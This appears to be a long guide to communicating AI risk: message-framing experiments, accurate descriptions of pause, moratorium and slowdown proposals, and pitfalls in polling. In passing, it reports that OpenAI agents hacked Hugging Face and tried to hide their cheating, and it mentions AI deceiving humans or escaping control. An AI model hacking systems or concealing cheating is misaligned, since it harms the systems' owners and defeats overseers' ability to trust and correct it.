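If jobs are the most compelling theme, a message about jobs should have an effect compared with no message. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either nothing or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician about AI, automation and work.

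Among people who read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4. But the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition, and the balanced and optimistic ones reduced it by about 3 points. Around 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign, and about 3 per cent did. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted politicians to intervene.

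These results are compatible with the Seismic ranking, since an extinction message might have done even worse. They show that the most compelling theme can shift opinion for a while without producing any action. The American election and the fall of the German government both happened between the two surveys, and may also have weakened the effect of a statement that people had read once.

Longer messages can have larger immediate effects. In May 2024, researchers gave about 850 Americans a mock news article of some 400 words on AI's risks, gave a similar number one on its benefits, and gave 1,330 only a definition of AI. The articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, and the benefit article raised it by 0.24. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21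 points but reduced trust in science by about the same amount.

Both articles combined several themes, so it is unclear which theme caused the effects. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so the experiment partly compared careful readers with an unfiltered group, which may have exaggerated the effects.

Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* and showed them five quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. They did the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes a federal ban on state AI laws.

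| Who said it | Gist of the quotation | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster science will greatly improve people's lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | America must cut red tape so its companies can win | 35% |
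| Marc Andreessen, a technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The quotations differ in length, subject and vocabulary, so the gaps between them have many possible causes, and we can't conclude that a call for care works better than an attack on the rich. The Pope asked for moral discernment, which is hard to oppose and commits nobody to a law. None of the quotations mentions extinction. The most useful comparison may be between Altman and Andreessen. Among voters, 32 per cent agreed with Andreessen and 31 per cent disagreed, but only 18 per cent disagreed with Altman, who named a particular benefit instead of praising AI in general.

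A message on a familiar theme can still be sensational. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that populist videos about AI raised support for the Democratic Party more than videos on other topics. Its sample script begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs", without saying who projected it. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls the claim false and accuses Blue Rose Research of "optimizing disinformation", but accepts that people's worries about work are real. If a test measures only votes for a party, an exaggeration can score as well as a fact, so somebody has to check the script before testing.

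### Fear, hope and a mixture

Most of these comparisons change the subject of a message. Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, kept the subject the same and changed the tone for her dissertation. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read an article explaining that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it escapes control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read nothing.

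The fear article raised readers' estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among those who read the fear article, 9 per cent called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. But readers found the fear article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

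The fear article also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. People who felt more afraid supported the pause more, while those who felt more hopeful supported it less. That makes sense, because someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to want a pause.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between their tones were not statistically significant. Average support was highest for the hopeful article, and an automatic summary on the forum where the study appeared wrongly presented this as evidence that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation". Communicators often make the same mistake when they test their own messages and choose a winner based on a difference that could easily be due to chance.

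The hope and fear articles both made people somewhat more likely to say they would read about AI risk or talk about it with others.

Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, and a reader of the post pointed out that some other difference between the articles might explain the results. For example, the hope article contained facts that the fear article left out. People's feelings were not randomly assigned either, so someone who already wanted a pause may have found the article more frightening for that reason.

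A campaigner for a pause could take this as a reason to choose fear, and a campaigner for an agency could choose fear, hope or a mixture. For someone who wants to inform people, the mixture is probably the most accurate, because the other two both leave something out. The fear article omitted the safety work, and the hope article dwelt on it. A writer who chooses the mixture should include only safety work that exists and say how well it works, instead of adding a cheerful paragraph to soften the ending.

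### Giving people something effective to do

Health researchers have long argued about frightening messages. The largest attempt to settle the matter, by Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples containing 27,372 people. On average, messages designed to frighten people moved their attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the more frightening message moved further than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

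Frightening messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which tells people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. A leaflet about HIV, for example, can explain that condoms are easy to use and greatly reduce the risk. Messages without such a statement still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Messages also did better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, rather than something people have to keep up, such as exercise.

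Other researchers are less confident. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts this result with a 2013 analysis of six studies, which found that threats had an effect only if people felt able to do something about them. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think fear makes people defensive and works only in very rare cases. Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, and the only study that measured behaviour found that frightening people made no difference to how many got a tetanus vaccine.

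Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that even Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the large analysis, advised against using fear alone. She thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

The two sides disagree about what happens when a message offers no remedy, but both have evidence that a remedy helps. The Oxford study also suggests that it helps, since people's support for regulation seemed to depend even more on believing it would work than on fear.

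AI is a harder case than smoking, though. A smoker who quits reduces their own risk, whatever other smokers do. A voter who writes to a senator about AI changes the risk by a minute amount, and only if many others write too. "Sign this petition and save humanity" is therefore a false efficacy statement, and a campaigner who is scrupulous about the danger can easily overlook it. An honest one is more modest. For example, about an invented bill:

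> Congress will vote in March on whether AI companies must report break-ins like this one. The law wouldn't prevent break-ins, but the public would find out about them sooner. Telling your representative what you think takes about five minutes.

This is a request to do one thing once, and it doesn't overstate what the law could do. Someone who opposes the law can also take the same five minutes.

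People can also object to fear on ethical grounds. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* mentions the concern that it is wrong to frighten people deliberately in order to persuade them, whether or not it works. The objection is strongest when the fear comes from music, pictures or a stranger's tragedy rather than the facts. An editor can reduce a draft to its factual claims and check how frightening it still is.

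### Campaigning on jobs to prevent extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risks, but they advise communicators to begin with jobs, children and relationships. One objection is that this is misleading, because if a campaign's leaders mainly fear extinction but talk only about chatbots and teenagers, their supporters don't know what they are supporting.

They answer that the same measures can serve both purposes. Public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These measures could later help contain more dangerous AI. They call this "spillover" and compare it to how worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy grew into general environmental policy.

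They admit that spillover may not happen. Politicians might stop at parental controls or an age limit for chatbots, which would calm the public without reducing catastrophic risks. Industry might also dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic.

The argument is also weaker for jobs than for children, although the message about jobs did best in the test. Retraining, unemployment benefits and a tax on robots might help people who lose their work, but they wouldn't stop an AI system from escaping control. Battiston and colleagues found that the pessimistic statement about work raised support for redistribution and education as well as for regulation. A complete halt to AI development could even threaten jobs by causing a recession, and a campaigner who had recruited people to protect their jobs would then have to explain why they should accept that risk.

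Suppose a man asks his neighbours to sign a petition for a speed bump because children play in the street, but his main reason is that traffic noise keeps him awake. He hasn't lied, because the children are in danger and the bump would slow the cars as well as quieten the street. But a neighbour who later learns his main reason may wonder what else he left out, and would have a real grievance if he had chosen a design that cut noise but did little for safety.

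The reply about shared measures is therefore good when the measure serves both purposes and the campaign is open about both. It fails when the law campaigners want is much stricter than the stated problem would justify, because then supporters can't judge whether the law's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The campaign needs only one sentence to be open, such as "We also support this law because we think more advanced AI could escape human control." The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that such a sentence wouldn't make people care less about present harms. Being open might still make the campaign less credible to some people.

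A message can cover both present and future risks by starting with current problems, moving to recent incidents and ending with future dangers, including extinction. Engagious recommends this order after its focus groups on the Hugging Face break-in.

### One message or many

The Seismic results differ somewhat by age and politics. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to the theme of inequality, and the theme of weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest groups. Trippenbach and colleagues also sorted people in five countries into 20 types and recommended concentrating on two that vote and protest more than most. They call these "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs, and "World Guardians", who worry more about society than about themselves.

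*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a campaign would gain little by tailoring its message to each person. In May 2024, GPT-4 argued against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and of 1,819 on the role of teachers' political opinions in schools. Some participants read a general argument, and others read one that GPT-4 had fitted to their personal details and beliefs. Two more groups had a short conversation with the model, which argued directly with one group and encouraged the other to find their own reasons to change their minds.

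Nearly all of these approaches moved people's opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the personalised argument nor conversation was clearly better than the general argument. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points, so any benefit from tailoring was small.

Argyle and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result. Some other researchers have found benefits from tailoring, and more intimate information or a longer conversation might have worked better. GPT-4 was also a much weaker model than those of late 2026. People have firmer opinions about immigration than about AI, so the result may not apply to AI.

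A campaign can choose who receives its message without rewriting it for each reader. A small campaign may do well to advertise where World Guardians will see it, because they are more likely to act, and still use the same text for everyone. A single text is also easier to check for accuracy. A campaign that writes several versions should be willing to publish them side by side, so that parents who read about chatbots can also see what it told Trump voters about weapons.

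## Describing a pause proposal accurately

The best-known policy that AI campaigners ask for is a pause, but people use that word for very different proposals. One would have paused the largest training runs for six months. Another would indefinitely stop factories from making the chips used to train AI. Somebody could sensibly support the first and oppose the second, so writers have to make clear which one they mean.

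Four terms help distinguish the proposals. A pause is a temporary stop to a specified kind of AI development, with an end date or a condition for resuming. A moratorium is a formal suspension, which may be temporary or indefinite. A slowdown, which people in the industry call pacing, lets development continue at a deliberately reduced rate. A ban has no planned end, but may include conditions for lifting it.

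### Seven questions

A description of a pause proposal should explain what would stop, what would continue, whom the proposal would bind and at what threshold it would apply. It should also explain how long the pause would last, what would end it and how anyone would enforce it.

Five proposals have had most of the attention. The first two are the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter and its 2025 superintelligence statement. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the key sentences of both. The third is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) sets out its terms. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, describes the fourth in an opinion article,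 *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026). The fifth is Dario Amodei's plan to pace the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes its passage on waiting periods.

| | 2023 open letter | 2025 statement | Sanders–Casar bill | Krueger's moratorium | Amodei's pacing plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence, permanently; development of other advanced AI, temporarily | Production of chips that can train AI | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones, for a set period |
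| What continues? | Use of existing systems and all other AI work | All other AI development | AI below the threshold | Running approved models | Training, sales and other research |
| Whom does it bind? | All AI labs | Not stated | AI developers in the United States | Chipmakers and chip owners in every country | Frontier companies, if Congress passes a law; so far only Anthropic |
| At what threshold? | "More powerful than GPT-4", with no measure of power | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Ban: AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity. Pause: 10²⁵ training operations | The type of chip, not the size of the model | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" |
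| For how long? | At least six months | No end date | Ban: for ever. Pause: no fixed length | Indefinitely | 60 to 90 days per model in the proposed law; 14 days at Anthropic |
| What ends it? | Time | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Ban: nothing. Pause: a new department has its staff and its rules | A later decision to lift it | The period runs out, unless a government agency lengthens it |
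| How would anyone enforce it? | Labs stop voluntarily and verifiably; governments step in if they don't | Not stated | Up to 20 years in prison; forced closure of companies | Governments control existing chips, and new ones can't train models | Evaluators inside companies, audits, and government power to block a model |

Only the letter asked for a simple pause. The statement asks for a ban with a condition for lifting it, and the bill combines a permanent ban with a pause. Krueger wants an indefinite moratorium, and Amodei wants a slowdown.

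The statement leaves two points unspecified because it is a single sentence written to collect signatures, so people who want quite different laws can all sign it. A reporter can therefore say that thousands of people want a prohibition on superintelligence, but not that they agree on who should enforce it.

The thresholds need the most explanation, because few readers know what 10²⁵ operations means in practice. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many. So the bill's pause would apply to the successors of all today's leading models, not just to much more powerful systems in the distant future, and a writer who explains this can leave the number out.

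The bill also sets a lower threshold for "superintelligence" than the statement does, and the sponsors set it lower still when they announced the bill on 3 September. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Stan, the bill they introduced 20 days later covers AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A reporter who works from the summary will therefore describe a wider ban than the one in the bill. The terms may change again, because the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

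Calling Amodei's plan a pause would be the most obvious mistake. He writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", and in September he had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Critics who want a stop agree that he isn't offering one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the second essay.

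One part of the plan is a temporary stop. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026). The headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this delay accurately. "Anthropic pauses AI development" would be wrong, because the company's research continues. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

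### What "a halt to progress" gets wrong

The bill that Sanders and Casar announced would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. On the day of the announcement, ITIF (2026) published a statement by its president, Daniel Castro. He calls the bill a "sweeping ban on future advances" and ends by urging America to lead in advanced AI, "not ban it". He never mentions the pause or what would end it. An invented headline such as "Sanders bill would ban advanced AI development" makes the same mistake, because it describes the pause on other advanced AI as a ban.

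ITIF has some excuse. The full text wasn't out that day, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted, and the summary's definition was very broad. A ban on AI that matches people at a broad range of tasks would rule out many advances. It might have covered OpenAI's Astra model, released the same day, which OpenAI's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence (usually meaning AI that equals people at most mental work). But ITIF could have written "a permanent ban on the most capable AI and an open-ended pause on the rest", which is accurate and almost as alarming.

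Most of these proposals would leave existing AI systems in use, which is one reason "a halt to progress" describes them poorly. Training a model is separate from running it, and most proposals restrict training. Similarly, if governments banned the building of new airliners, the existing fleet could keep flying. The 2023 letter said that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a stricter regime that prohibits training above a set amount of computation. Even under that regime, people could keep running today's systems, because these aren't catastrophically dangerous. Krueger's plan would also let people run models, but only approved ones.

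The Sanders–Casar bill is less clear on this point. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But Casar also pointed to its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, so a strict regulator might find that the ban already covers some current models. Supporters therefore shouldn't promise that everyone will keep the chatbot they use now.

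Some research would continue too, though how much depends on the proposal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a limit on training computation, even one below what companies commonly use, would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. The regime in *The Closing Window* addresses this by restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. The phrase "a halt to progress in general-purpose AI" would be roughly accurate for that regime and for Krueger's, which aims to keep chips from being used to advance the frontier, but false for the letter and for Amodei's plan. Under all of these proposals, doctors could still look for new uses of existing models and engineers could study how to make them safer.

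Most of the proposals also say when development could resume. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, accuses the writer Scott Alexander of overlooking this when arguing against pauses by a single company. In the version Irving defends, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stops its frontier training and moves the staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training. Irving adds that Alexander admits "deep into the post" to arguing against a weaker version, so readers who stopped earlier would have missed the admission.

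Journalists with no side in the dispute make smaller mistakes of the same kind. Stan's article has an accurate headline, but the title shown in shared links says that the bill "would pause AI", leaving out the word "advanced". MeriTalk, a technology news site, wrote that the pause would last until Congress establishes safety rules, but the sponsors give that job to the new department. MeriTalk may have been thinking of another Sanders bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) received in March and which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Under that bill, companies could still train whatever they liked in their existing data centres. Roll Call began its report with "industry and government calls for a pause", but the industry's best-known call, Amodei's, was for a slowdown.

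### When "just a pause" says too little

Supporters of a pause have a motive to describe it with the mildest word. Krueger wants a moratorium that is "immediate, indefinite, and international", but the same article also calls it a "pause" and says that "we can stop AI". A reader who sees only "pause" may imagine something like the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

Krueger calls the technical part of the plan a "hardwired" pause. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. That would make cheating harder, but it would presumably also make the moratorium slow to reverse, which people deciding whether to support the plan would want to know. Even after a government lifted the moratorium, companies that wanted to resume training would have to wait for factories to make new chips.

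Sanders has distinguished more carefully between a pause and a ban. On X he called for "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, makes the same distinction. But his post described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human" that could operate beyond our control. The sponsors' summary that day also covered AI that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, so someone who agreed with the post might have been surprised by how much the bill would ban.

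Sanders's own words are also sometimes weaker than his bill, which would do far more than slow AI down. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he told the Associated Press, in an interview quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) put the remark in its headline. Sanders described the bill more accurately in a statement, where he said that a driver racing towards a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal" but hits the brakes.

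"Temporary" can also mislead when the pause ends with an event and not on a date. The bill's pause would last until a new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Hiring experts and writing rules from scratch could take years, and a president or Congress that disliked the department could withhold staff and money. Companies would also face new restrictions after the pause. They would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a product.

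Supporters of a slowdown can mislead people by promising too much. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means. As a result, opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters "claim benefits that wouldn't actually manifest". Lifland estimates that if every improved model from January 2027 had to wait 60 to 90 days before being used to help build the next one, AI would take over all AI research about two months later, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these events by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain, and he would prefer longer waits. A campaigner who says that a law requiring a 60-to-90-day wait would "give us time to get AI right" should also say that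 the extra time may be a matter of months.

A slowdown can also be stricter than it sounds. Anthropic has promised to try a two-week wait, but that phrase doesn't describe the law Amodei wants, which would let the government block the release, internal use or training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. It would also let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period substantially.

### Lost benefits, China and pauses that never end

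An opponent who describes a proposal correctly may still have good reasons to reject it. The three main objections are that people would lose benefits, that China would gain an advantage and that development might never resume. These objections apply much more strongly to some of the five proposals than to others.

ITIF argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. It says these benefits are "already tangible" while the risks are mostly still speculative, and it thinks safety research can proceed alongside development. If a pause delays a lifesaving treatment by even a year, some of the people who needed it that year will die. Amodei gives AI's benefits as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause.

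Supporters reply that most of the benefits would be delayed rather than lost, and that some wouldn't be delayed at all. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs too. The specialised programs that predict the shapes of proteins have needed much less computation than the bill's threshold, so biologists could keep improving them. Supporters also think that a catastrophe would deprive humanity of all the benefits. These arguments support a pause better than they support a permanent ban. If only a superintelligence could find certain cures, a permanent ban would prevent their discovery, and its supporters have to argue that those cures aren't worth the danger.

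A delay is also more useful if developers can learn from their models during it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have learned much from the models of the time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He uses this to argue for a slowdown, but the same argument can support a pause.

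The objection about China is that other countries won't stop just because the United States does. ITIF says the bill would give China a strategic advantage and do nothing to remove the underlying risks. It doesn't mention that the bill directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls. The objection still applies, though, because the pause would begin at once, whether or not China had agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, wanted "a more measured approach". Its chief executive had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

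Supporters have given at least three different answers:

- Lifland would pause AI research first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind.
- Krueger thinks that control of chips makes trust unnecessary. A country that wanted to cheat would have to hide a large number of existing chips or make new ones in secret, and inference-only chips would be useless for training even if someone stole them.
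- Amodei offers a reply that supports only a slowdown. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the United States has other ways to hold China back and a big enough lead to afford reasonable precautions.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long safety work would take. If researchers need a year and the American lead is a year, the United States can slow down alone. Lifland thinks researchers need many years and the lead is much shorter, so a deal with China is probably necessary. No one knows either figure with any confidence, so a writer who reports one man's conclusion should include his assumption about time.

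Krueger's answer depends on whether governments can find the chips. He and his co-authors calculate that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. If there were 20 million, the remaining 0.1 per cent would be 20,000 chips, which together could reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. But the leading models of 2026 take far more computation than that, and a secret project would find it hard to replace its chips as they wore out. The 99.9 per cent figure is an estimate by people who support the plan, so a description should attribute it to them.

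In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) gives an economic reason to fear that a pause would never end. In the short run, AI advances because investors fund it, and investors are easily scared. If they left during a pause, only the gradual improvement of computer chips would still push AI forward, and restarting would be difficult. A pause would therefore probably turn into an AI winter, a period in which money and interest dry up. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk. Leicht objects more mildly that it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position.

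Katja Grace doubts that a stop would last. She writes that "forever is a long time" and that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She also asks why the present generation should trust itself more than later ones to decide when to restart. Past AI winters give her doubts some support, because funding returned each time, though it took years. The example of human cloning suggests that a stop can last.

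This fear is a weak objection to a six-month pause with a fixed end date, and a stronger one to a pause that lasts until a department opens. Krueger's moratorium is indefinite by design, and the bill's ban on superintelligence is meant to be permanent, so anyone who objects to them on this ground has understood them correctly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals to limit AI development do plan for an end, because broad limits would give up possible benefits.

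A simple way to separate an objection from a misdescription is to restate the proposal accurately and see whether the objection still works. ITIF's would. It could have written, for example:

> This bill would pause work on America's best AI until a new department had written its rules, which could take years. China would be free to carry on. The bill would also permanently ban the most capable AI, and so prevent any cures that only such AI could find.

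Every sentence there is accurate or a fair argument, and a supporter would have to answer it. The same test applies to supporters. Those whose only reply to someone who fears a permanent stop is "it's only a pause" have no reply when the proposal is permanent or indefinite.

### One bill in 25 words, 100 words and a wrong version

The Sanders–Casar bill is the hardest of the five to summarise, because it contains both a ban and a pause. In 25 words:

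> A US bill would permanently ban AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, and pause other advanced AI development until a new department sets rules.

This has room for both verbs and for what ends the pause, but not for the threshold or the penalties. In 100 words:

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms humans at most tasks or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also immediately pause American development of other AI above a set amount of training computation, which the leading models exceed. The pause would end when a new federal department had enough staff and clear rules, however long that took. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

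And an invented wrong version, with mistakes from both sides:

> Bernie Sanders's new AI pause law will halt all progress and switch off the tools that millions of people use, while China races ahead. But it's only temporary. Companies can carry on as before once Congress passes some safety rules.

| Words | Fault |
|---|---|
| "AI pause" | Leaves out the permanent ban on superintelligence |
| "law will" | Treats a bill as if Congress had passed it |
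| "halt all progress" | Ignores AI below the threshold and new uses of existing models |
| "switch off the tools that millions of people use" | States as certain something that depends on how a regulator reads the ban |
| "while China races ahead" | Presents the critics' forecast as a fact, and leaves out the agreements that the bill tells the government to seek |
| "only temporary" | True of the pause, which has no fixed length, and false of the ban |
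| "carry on as before" | Leaves out the charters and the approval of new products |
| "once Congress passes some safety rules" | Names the wrong body, since the new department would write the rules |

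## Reading and writing polls about a pause

Pollsters have to describe a proposal in a sentence or two, often to people who have never heard of it, and their results vary widely. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 and prints the exact questions. Across the five, between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

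### Why one poll found 77 per cent and another 55

The highest and lowest figures both come from September. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30 per cent of American adults thought AI companies should stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent thought they should slow down until then. About a week earlier, CBS News and the polling company YouGov found 12 per cent for stopping and 43 per cent for slowing down.

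| | Quinnipiac | CBS News/YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Until their safety can be evaluated" | None |
| What would stop or slow down | Development of "powerful AI systems" | AI research and development in general |
| Answers | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5%, don't know or no answer 4% | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, current pace 37%, faster 7% |
| How people answered | By telephone | Online |
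| Dates | 24 to 27 September | 16 to 18 September |
| Sample | 1,202 adults, margin of error 3.5 points | 2,051 adults, margin of error 2.5 points |

Chance can't explain the 22-point gap between the two polls. The margin of error for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, √(3.5² + 2.5²), or about 4.3 points.

Most of the difference comes from the people who chose "stop", which was 18 points more popular in Quinnipiac's poll, whereas "slow down" was only 4 points more popular. This may be because Quinnipiac's stop would last only until somebody had evaluated the systems, which makes it a pause, while "stop development" with no stated end could mean a ban. The word "powerful" may also have raised support, because somebody who wants research on medical software to continue can still support stopping work on a few giant models.

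These guesses are plausible, but we can't confirm them from the two polls, which differed in many other ways. Some people answer differently when they hear a human voice than when they read questions on a screen. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced their bill on 23 September, after CBS had finished and the day before Quinnipiac began. Earlier questions in each survey may also have put people in a different mood. The six words of the condition therefore may not explain the whole gap.

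The 77 per cent figure is also easy to misreport as support for a pause, although 47 per cent of respondents chose a slowdown instead. The 77 per cent can fairly be said to want companies at least to slow down until their systems' safety could be evaluated, since people who want a stop presumably prefer a slowdown to the current pace. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) said that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. That fits CBS's own figures, but as a summary of Quinnipiac's poll it would leave out the nearly one-third of respondents who chose a stop.

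### What happens when only the wording changes

To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups in the same poll. YouGov did this in April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. It divided 1,000 American citizens into three groups and asked all of them whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", varying only the introduction to the question.

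| Introduction | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 22% |
| More than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of the risks | 61% | 19% |
| The same, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested". But with about 333 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 7 points, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Everyone had also just answered questions about nine ways humanity might end, so even the group without an introduction was already thinking about danger. The test suggests that mentioning supporters and critics makes little difference, but because all three groups judged the same short pause, it can't show what would happen if the pause had no end date or covered all AI research.

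A few days earlier, YouGov (2023) had asked 20,810 adults the version that mentioned only the technology leaders, and 69 per cent supported a pause. In the later poll, 61 per cent supported a pause when asked the same question. The letter was fresher in people's minds the first time, the rest of the questionnaire was different, and the later poll included only citizens. A reader who saw only the 69 per cent with the introduction and the 57 per cent without it might conclude that the introduction added 12 points, but its effect in the randomised comparison was about 4 points. Anyone who compares Quinnipiac with CBS could make the same mistake.

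Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a similar question that month. It told 2,444 Americans that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and it offered a neutral answer. It estimated that 51 per cent of adults supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed one and 20 per cent were neutral. Rethink Priorities thinks its more balanced wording may explain the lower support. But YouGov's figure hardly fell when its question also mentioned critics, so the neutral option or how Rethink Priorities recruited respondents may have mattered more.

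Rethink Priorities recruited its participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A later one-question survey of 1,484 Americans on the same website got the opposite result, with more people against a pause than for it. It asked whether participants agreed or disagreed with the statement "I support a pause on further AI research". They could first watch videos in which experts warned about extinction, which should have raised support if they had any effect. The most likely explanation is that "further AI research" includes nearly everything people hope to get from AI, and that the statement set no end date. This is also only a guess, because the surveys differed in their dates and in how they weighted answers as well.

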